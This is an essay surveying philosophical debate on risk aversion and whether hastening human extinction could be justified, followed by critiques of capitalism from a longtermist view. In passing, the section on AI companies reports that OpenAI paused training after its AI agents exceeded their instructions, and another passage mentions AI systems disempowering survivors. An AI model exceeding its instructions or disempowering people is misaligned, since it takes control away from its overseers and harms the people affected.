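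Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation of the hikers' case is that the leader has a duty to avoid exposing people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. And it would explain why you can give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew allows for the raffle by restricting his principle to choices that might cause harm, but they think it simpler to appeal to harm directly. They claim only that such a duty would explain the intuitions better, not that it exists.

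Pettigrew could reply that a patient who agrees to a procedure has shown some willingness to take the risk. He could also change the hikers' case. If the leader knew that all eight would want to go on, many people would think she could go on without asking. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would have to treat the hikers' known wishes as a kind of consent, which would bring their explanation closer to his. In the 2024 version, Pettigrew uses a different case, in which the organiser of an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic can pay for better air filters or better food. Most guests are risk-averse, so he thinks the organiser should buy the filters. But the organiser might also owe it to the guests not to expose them to infection, so this case does not decide between the two explanations either.

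### People who do not yet exist

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that many choices change who will exist, so even a choice with bad results may leave no one worse off than they would otherwise have been. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that such choices can also change what attitudes to risk people will have.

In "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up risk-averse. The later child will certainly have a satisfactory life, and will grow up risk-seeking. Suppose that the very happy life is worth 10, the very unhappy life −10 and the satisfactory life 2. The gamble of having the earlier child is then worth −5 with a risk-averse function of x² and about 4 with a risk-seeking function of √x, compared with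 2 for having the later child.

If you have the earlier child, that child is risk-averse, so by their attitude you should have waited. If you have the later child, that child's attitude favours the gamble, so you should not have waited. Whichever child you have, you ought to have had the other. Such a rule cannot guide you, because you would need to know what you will choose before you could work out what to choose. It also implies that you acted wrongly in having a child who was certain to have a satisfactory life, just because that child likes risk.

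A natural solution is to judge each option by the attitudes people would have if you chose it, as the philosopher Krister Bykvist proposed for a similar puzzle about changing preferences. On this approach, the earlier child's prospects are worth −5 and the later child's are worth 2, so you should wait.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with another case, "City or Suburb?", in which your child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy wherever you live. Either life would be slightly better in the suburb, but the child would grow up risk-averse there and risk-seeking in the city. The possible lives are worth, say, 11 and −9 in the suburb, and 10 and −10 in the city. Judged by each child's own attitude to risk, the suburb is worth −4 and the city about 4. Bykvist's solution therefore implies that you should move to the city, although the child there would have the same chances of slightly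 worse lives. It also requires using different attitudes to risk for different options, which Buchak's theory forbids.

These cases show that Pettigrew has no acceptable general method for combining the attitudes of people whose existence depends on the choice. They less clearly undermine his conclusion about extinction, because he claims only that we should reject a risky option if we would reject it on behalf of each population that might exist. "Earlier or Later?" does not meet that condition, because the two children's attitudes favour different options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the condition is unlikely to hold for humanity's future, and that the puzzles would return even if every possible population were risk-averse, but to different degrees. But if all of them were risk-averse enough to reject the gamble on survival, those differences would not change his conclusion.

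Whether future people will be that cautious is an empirical question. Pettigrew admits that people in a long and happy future might evolve to be bolder, once scarcity no longer made caution advantageous. But he argues that these people would be the lucky ones, and that those who would suffer in a miserable future should count for more.

Mogensen's separate objection concerns the order in which we add things up. Pettigrew adds up everyone's well-being in each possible outcome, then applies a single risk function to the totals. We could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person, given their own attitude to risk, and then combine the results. Mogensen uses a case with the same structure as Ann and Bob's to show that the two methods can give different results. Respect for people's attitudes seems to require the second method, since it matches what they all prefer. But a consequentialist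 cannot prefer one policy to another when their outcomes are equally good whatever happens.

The second method also fails when it is uncertain who will exist. Someone who does not exist in one possible outcome has no level of well-being there, so we cannot work out how good the gamble is for them. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but their attitudes would be nearly irrelevant to the distant future. We could treat non-existence as a well-being of zero, which Mogensen finds incredible. Or we could evaluate each possible population separately and then apply the risk function again, but Mogensen shows that this can lower a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56 merely because one possible outcome now includes an extra person with a life worth living.

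Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of this objection in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He argues that we must justify to people our choice of a risk function, not the act that results from it. Utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are good but not how to weigh risks in pursuing them, so we can settle that by consulting those affected. Suppose two risk-averse people can have 2 units of well-being each, or can toss a coin for 5, with the loser getting nothing. Both would prefer the safe option, but the toss is certain to produce the larger total, 5 rather than 4. Pettigrew accepts that a utilitarian should choose the toss against their wishes.

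Mogensen replies that if only good outcomes matter morally, nothing requires us to consult those affected about risk. Such a requirement would have to come from respect for persons, and it would be strange if respect governed the choice of a risk function but did not allow people to object when we override a preference they all share. Mogensen's argument seems the stronger one. But neither his objection nor Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's points about other people's attitudes address Pettigrew's argument about donors who are risk-averse themselves.

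### Would a risk-averse person hasten extinction?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suppose that we are strongly risk-averse and that avoiding a long miserable future is our overriding priority. They argue that hastening extinction may still be a poor way to do this. We could work directly against the possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of misery by making a happy or middling future likelier than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction likelier. Direct work would also be more feasible and would help people alive today.

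Pettigrew's figures strengthen this reply. In his model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of a long miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion. Direct work that lowered it by the same amount, by making a miserable future middling instead, would be better. Pettigrew considers charities that improve the future as well as changing how likely it is, but he assumes that both charities improve it equally. He does not compare the Quiet End Foundation with a charity that spends everything on preventing misery.

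A supporter of extinction might say that it would remove the causes of misery for good, while otherwise they could always return. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that there is no realistic way to end humanity quietly. Most people want children or sex, and even Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that the movement will fail, because it would need everyone to comply without a single accident. Anyone seriously trying to end humanity would have to use methods such as burning fossil fuels to cause catastrophic climate change, building weapons for a war between great powers, or rushing the development of dangerous AI. Each could leave survivors who were worse off than before. They might live on a hotter planet without fossil fuels, in a world too divided by war to cooperate, or under AI systems that had disempowered them. On Pettigrew's figures, such a side effect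 would cancel the benefit if it raised the probability of long-term misery by just 1 in a trillion.

This is the most convincing part of the paper, and it answers both versions of Pettigrew's argument, but it does not fully defend longtermism. In Pettigrew's model, a risk-averse donor would rather do nothing than give to the Happy Future Fund, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not show otherwise. Their reply suggests a partial defence, since preventing a war that could either end humanity or leave it miserable reduces both risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, likewise considers extinction and extreme suffering together, partly because measures against one can make the other more likely.

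Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's case against hastening extinction depends on what people can actually do, and would be weaker if someone found a quick and painless method that was certain to work. They do not argue that humanity's survival would be good. They also leave open whether extinction sooner would be better than extinction later if those were the only options, and say only that there are others.

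### The two planets

Even a supporter of extinction might want to wait, since humanity could use the time to learn more or to prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an unrealistic example to show that Buchak's theory can undermine this reason.

Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 30% chance that civilisation becomes a dystopia wherever it survives, and a 70% chance that it becomes a utopia. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and each extinct planet 0. With the risk function r(x) = x², letting civilisation continue on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity prefers extinction. It can end itself now, or wait, with a 50% chance of developing the technology to reach the other planet and end civilisation there too.

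| Outcome on the other planet | Probability if we act now | Weight | Probability if we wait | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopia (−100) | 30% | 0.51 | 15% | 0.2775 |
| Extinction (0) | – | – | 50% | 0.6 |
| Utopia (100) | 70% | 0.49 | 35% | 0.1225 |

Acting now scores −51 + 49 = −2, while waiting scores −27.75 + 12.25 = −15.5. Waiting halves the probabilities of both dystopia and utopia. But under the theory, the weight on utopia falls to a quarter of what it was, while the weight on dystopia falls by only a little under half.

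This is strange because a risk-averse humanity that could reach the other planet would want to end civilisation there, which scores 0 rather than −2. Waiting would let it do what it would then think best, yet it should prefer not to have that option. It could avoid the loss by waiting and promising never to use the technology, which would bring the score back to −2. But once it had the technology, it would want to break the promise.

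Pettigrew had discussed another problem with sequences of choices. Sheila might make two cautious choices and see 98 new species, when two risky ones would have guaranteed her 100. He replied that if she knew about both choices in advance, she would choose the risky pair. Foresight does not help in the two-planet case, where waiting looks worse because humanity already knows what it would do later.

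Kowalczyk and Venkatesh contrast this result with a remark by Bernard Williams, who suggested that if we really took on all the suffering in the world, we would annihilate the planet and others like it. Someone who wanted above all to prevent suffering would have a reason to delay human extinction so that humans could destroy other planets too, whereas someone who wanted above all to avoid risk might not. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not say whether this is a weighty reason to reject Buchak's theory.

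## Capitalism, effective altruism and the long-term future

In "Capitalism and the Very Long Term", Venkatesh argues that the economic system that would best serve the far future is probably less capitalist than the one we have now. Longtermists usually ask what a donor or a government should do about the far future, and they have mostly defended capitalism or not discussed it. Venkatesh wants them to take capitalism's critics seriously. He also wants anticapitalists to stop conceding that capitalism, however unjust, makes people better off.

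### The two theses

Venkatesh defines capitalism as an economic structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production, subject to market competition, because they own the property. A command economy is not capitalist, because officials make these decisions through political power. An economy of worker cooperatives would not be capitalist either, even if it had competitive markets, because people would make decisions as members of the cooperatives, not as private owners. Capitalism is a matter of degree. States play some part in production everywhere, but he calls today's economies capitalist because private owners predominate.

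He argues for two claims:

- **Weak anticapitalism:** concern for long-term well-being supports making the economy less capitalistic.
- **Strong anticapitalism:** it supports replacing the economy with one in which capitalism is not predominant.

He is more confident of the weak claim, and says that even his case for that falls short of proof.

The far future matters here because so many people may live in it. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's most conservative estimate of the expected number still to come is 100 trillion, although other researchers think that falling birth rates make it much lower. Venkatesh assumes only that effects on these people count for something when we judge an economic system, and he does not need the longtermist claim that they matter most. He also thinks that economic systems are more likely than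 individual acts to have lasting effects, since the results of a single donation may fade. But capitalism is only a few centuries old, and most of its effects may fade too. His argument is therefore most persuasive about irreversible harms, such as extinction.

### Future people and market prices

An externality is an effect on other people that market prices do not reflect. Passers-by enjoy a front garden without paying the gardener, and the price of cigarettes does not reflect neighbours' dislike of the smoke. Markets therefore tend to produce too few gardens and too much smoke. A firm deciding whether to burn coal compares its price with that of other fuels, and ignores the damage its emissions will do to people not yet born. People in the far future cannot buy or sell anything today, so every effect on them seems to be an externality.

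The philosopher John Broome described how future people's interests might still affect prices. A forester is choosing whether to plant oaks or redwoods, which nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest before she dies, and the buyer will pay more if the next buyer is likely to pay more, and so on down to the owner who finally sells the timber. The tastes of people centuries from now can therefore influence what she plants.

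Venkatesh replies that the chain of owners will probably break. Suppose the forester has good reason to think that people in 10,000 years will prefer cherry trees. She can profit from this only if people keep buying and selling the forest until then. A government might expropriate it, an invader might seize it, people might abolish money or come to think it wrong to sell land, or civilisation might collapse. If the chain had, say, a 5% chance of breaking each century, it would have a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000.

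Even an unbroken chain would not help with public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them and without leaving less for anyone else. A stable climate and humanity's survival are examples. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, develops a technology that makes extinction much less likely. If it seeks only profit, it will use the technology only if the cost is less than the value of the extra safety to its own shareholders. Other people would be safer whether or not they paid, so few would pay, and future people could not pay. Alphabet might also profit from a slightly useful AI system that made extinction more likely, because other people would bear most of the risk.

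### Discounting

Discounting a benefit means giving it less weight the later it comes. Investors discount money at roughly the interest rate they could earn elsewhere. Venkatesh uses a rate of 1.7% a year, the 30-year average return on long-term US government debt after inflation. At that rate $20 grows to about $108 in a century, so an investor would rather have $20 now than $100 then. Over a thousand years, $20 grows to more than $400 million.

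A longtermist planner would also discount future benefits slightly, because society might not survive to enjoy them. In his review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern put this risk at 0.1% a year. At that rate, $100 in a century is worth about $90 today.

Venkatesh argues that investors will always have reason to discount the future more than society should. A catastrophe that ended society would also end its capital markets, but a revolution could end capital markets and leave society intact, or even better off, so investors face an extra risk. Managers have reason to discount even more than investors, because their own firm may fail, they may retire before an investment pays off, and investors often reward them for quick returns. Giving managers shares would only make them discount as much as owners do.

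His figures exaggerate the gap, however. He says that his dollars stand for well-being, but 1.7% is a rate for money, while Stern's 0.1% is a rate for well-being. If future people are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, so even a planner who cares equally about everyone has reason to discount money. Economists often use the Ramsey equation for this, which *Ethics of the Far Future* (2021) gives as:

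r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money or consumption, δ is the discount rate for well-being, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 0.1%, η is 1 and g is 1.3%, then r is 1.4%, which is not far below the market rate. Over a few decades, the planner and the investor would often make the same choices. But the planner would give a benefit a thousand years away about 19 times as much weight as the investor would. So Venkatesh's point about risk still holds, but it matters mainly for very distant benefits.

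### Immortal investors

*Ethics of the Far Future*, an article in Inquiries Journal, which publishes students' work, responds to a version of Venkatesh's paper he presented at a 2021 conference in Sheffield. The article argues that investors discount the future largely because they will die. Someone with forty years to live gains little from a return in four hundred years. But the law allows a corporation to exist forever, and its shareholders cannot demand their capital back. Drawing on the work of Andrew Schwartz, the article proposes that corporations act as "immortal investors", which would seek profit but have no preference for getting it sooner.

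Such a corporation would still have to raise money from mortal investors, who might demand quick returns. But the article argues that some large institutions own shares in so much of the economy that damage done by one company lowers their returns from others, so they have a reason to press companies to take a longer view. It adds that mortal investors can profit from distant returns by selling their shares to younger people, who can later do the same.

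This second answer relies on a chain of owners like Broome's, and the chain could break in the same ways. Venkatesh's published paper does not mention the article, but it argues that even a firm that rationally pursued its own long-term interests would discount too much. An immortal corporation would still have to allow for the possibility that capital markets will end, and it could not charge future people for keeping them alive. The article concedes in a note that future people's interests would remain an externality, but suggests that patient corporations would choose long-term projects anyway because the returns would be so large. That seems optimistic, since nobody could collect most of the value of preventing extinction. The proposal is more promising as a way to reduce discounting, and it may well be easier to achieve than ending capitalism.

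### The argument from growth

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks concern for the far future is a reason to favour capitalism. Growth compounds, so a small difference in its rate eventually makes an enormous difference to how people live. An economy growing by 1% a year will be about seven times as large after two centuries, while one growing by 2% will be more than fifty times as large. Cowen concludes that our political choices should maximise the rate of sustainable growth. He credits capitalist institutions with the growth of the West and parts of Asia, and argues that the more we care about the distant future, the stronger the case for markets. If he is right, the gains from faster growth could easily outweigh the losses from externalities and discounting.

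Venkatesh makes four replies. He doubts that capitalism alone explains modern growth, which also coincided with scientific breakthroughs, fossil fuels, colonisation and the spread of the potato. He accepts that comparisons between countries such as North and South Korea are some evidence for capitalism, but thinks other differences between the countries make them hard to interpret.

He also argues that the best system for growth in the past may not be the best in the future. Marx thought that capitalism had greatly increased humanity's productive powers but would eventually hold them back. Venkatesh points out that this prediction could still come true, and that the alternatives to capitalism may now be better than feudalism was.

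Growth cannot compound forever, and this seems to be Venkatesh's best reply. MacAskill calculated that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If growth has a ceiling, a faster-growing economy only reaches it sooner. Reaching it a few centuries early would matter enormously to the people alive then, but much less than survival would over a million years.

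Finally, growth may not make lives better. Reported well-being does not closely follow national income over time, though researchers dispute this. Growth under capitalism has also brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction. A supporter of growth could reply that humanity has the technology to destroy itself but too little wealth or wisdom to manage it, and that faster growth would shorten this dangerous period. Economists have not settled this question, and Venkatesh concludes only that growth does not give us enough reason to dismiss his concerns.

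### Reforms and resistance to them

Governments could correct some of these failures without ending capitalism. They could tax emissions, pay for research into catastrophic risks, or require company directors to pursue long-term goals. They could also invest in projects that are too slow for private investors, or take over the arms, biotechnology, nuclear and AI industries. Venkatesh thinks long-term well-being supports at least some of these measures. Each would make the economy less capitalistic by giving the state more influence over production and private owners less, which completes his case for weak anticapitalism.

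When Venkatesh posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that most economists want to tax or regulate externalities, but few call themselves anticapitalists. The reader thought "anticapitalism" a misleading name for well-regulated capitalism. Venkatesh's definition allows him to use the name because it makes capitalism a matter of degree, and he says in the paper that such reforms could leave capitalism predominant. But the objection shows that the weak claim is less radical than it sounds, since a committed supporter of capitalism could accept it just by supporting a carbon tax.

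The strong claim is more controversial. Venkatesh defends it mainly by arguing that capitalists will resist the reforms as long as they are powerful. They tend to want lower taxes and less regulation than the average voter does. They can also withhold investment, fund political campaigns and influence opinion through the media they own. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that policy in the United States follows the preferences of the wealthiest citizens and business groups more closely than those of the average citizen.

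Governments have sometimes overruled capitalists, for example by banning child labour. Venkatesh argues that they usually did so under pressure from trade unions, social movements or voters who stood to benefit, and that future people cannot strike, demonstrate or vote.

The argument assumes that capitalism always produces a powerful capitalist class. John Rawls's "property-owning democracy" might avoid this by spreading ownership widely. Venkatesh notes that capitalism has never worked that way, but accepts that if it could, his argument would support either that system or strong anticapitalism.

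### Competition and AI companies

Venkatesh doubts that longtermists can rely on altruistic capitalists, although a few have given large sums to longtermist causes. The two most prominent, in his view, are Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a US court convicted of fraud, and Elon Musk. He accuses both of putting business interests ahead of ethics. Two people are not much evidence, and his argument about competition is stronger because it applies even to sincere altruists.

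He returns to the example of Alphabet, supposing that it now has a profitable technology so dangerous that it would be better not to release it. Its leaders hold it back for ethical reasons. Profits suffer, investors move their money to less scrupulous firms and the chief executive loses her job. Her successor also cares about the long-term future, but she releases the technology because she expects that otherwise she would lose her job too and a rival would release something similar anyway. Her position resembles that of George, Williams's chemist, who could not stop the weapons research by refusing to do it.

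Venkatesh thinks AI developers are already in this position, because many of them have grave fears about what they are building but competition forces them to continue. He cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. He also cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit founded by people worried about such risks and later sought investment as a for-profit company to keep up with its rivals.

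Developers have since shown that they can slow down, at least briefly. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after its AI agents exceeded their instructions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that its rival Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in November, which no incident had prompted. So "forced" is too strong, but a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation to slow the whole industry.

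Venkatesh finds the same pressure in other industries. Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, at first kept the bank out of the boom in US mortgage-backed securities, but expanded its business in them from 2005 after the bank's profits fell behind its rivals'. The writer Shoshana Zuboff claims Google began harvesting its users' data because it needed to attract investment after the dot-com crash.

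Venkatesh had already discussed Zuboff's work in "Surveillance Capitalism: a Marx-inspired account" (2021), where he argues that firms such as Google alienate and exploit their users in new ways. Zuboff likens the taking of data to robbery or the gathering of raw materials, while Venkatesh treats it as a voluntary sale, as Marx treated the sale of labour. He criticises capitalism there on traditional Marxist grounds, whereas "Capitalism and the Very Long Term" criticises it as inefficient.

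### Could another system do better?

Capitalism might neglect the future and still do better than any alternative. Venkatesh gives some reasons to expect that an alternative could do better, though he does not design one. Public goods already come largely from outside the capitalist part of the economy. States provide most schools and roads and fund research that is too slow to attract private investors, and volunteers write Wikipedia. He admits that theory and history favour capitalism for private goods, but thinks that such goods matter less for the long term.

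An ideal planner would discount the future less than investors do, but real politicians might not. They answer to voters who are alive now, and may neglect future people just as company managers do. Venkatesh replies that democracy leaves more room for altruism, because some people vote partly for the good of others, while a firm that puts others ahead of profit risks losing to competitors. If people become more altruistic over time, as many effective altruists expect, this advantage will grow.

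This is a reason for hope, but it does not show that a non-capitalist system would make humanity safer. States also compete with each other, and governments, including the Soviet Union's, built the world's nuclear weapons. A government that held back a dangerous weapon might fear its rivals as much as Alphabet's chief executive fears competitors. Preventing extinction is also a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave it to others, whatever its economic system. Venkatesh's argument would be stronger if he showed how a different economic system would change relations between states.

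### "Why not socialism?"

Venkatesh makes a simpler case in "Why not socialism?", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose title he borrowed from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. He argues that effective altruists already believe that the economy allocates resources badly and that concern for others can change how people behave. He concludes that they should be interested in socialism, which he describes as the pursuit of an economy based more on altruistic motives. But this does not show that such an economy would work, because someone who gives away a tenth of their salary may still need the other nine-tenths as a reason to go to work.

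He suggests that effective altruists have ignored socialism partly because no individual can change an economic system. He answers that large movements can change one, and have done so. He recommends that some effective altruists fund research into alternative economies, study the history of socialism and work with socialist politicians, but he does not ask the whole movement to become socialist.

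One reader complained that his definition covers everything from a market economy with generous redistribution to central planning. The difference matters because socialism's historical record is a much stronger objection to central planning than to redistribution within a market economy. Another reader, responding to his later post about the capitalism paper, said that anyone who advocates anticapitalism should explain why it has caused so much misery and how to avoid repeating it. That reader preferred to test new economic systems on a small scale.

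In "Why not socialism?", Venkatesh accepts that some socialist experiments did immense harm to people, and that anyone would rather have lived in West Germany than in East Germany. But he thinks that capitalism has done terrible harm too, especially if we count colonialism and climate change. He lists some socialist successes, including human development in the Indian state of Kerala, China's economic growth, Cuban healthcare and the Soviet Union's part in eradicating smallpox. He argues that even if socialism failed in the twentieth century, it might do better with more research and better technology.

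China is a poor example because its fastest growth came after reforms that gave markets and private firms a much larger role, which made its economy more capitalistic by Venkatesh's own definition. His other examples show that socialist governments can provide some public goods well, which supports part of his argument in the capitalism paper. They do not show how to prevent the abuses of power that made many socialist governments so destructive. He writes in the paper that we should be suspicious of people who claim to represent society's best interests, and that democracy is the best way yet found to hold them to account.

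Other readers worried that criticising capitalism would bring effective altruism ridicule without achieving much. Venkatesh had already said the main risk was losing wealthy donors. He replied that donors who support effective altruism must themselves think the economy allocates resources badly, and that changing the movement's beliefs to suit them would be dangerous.
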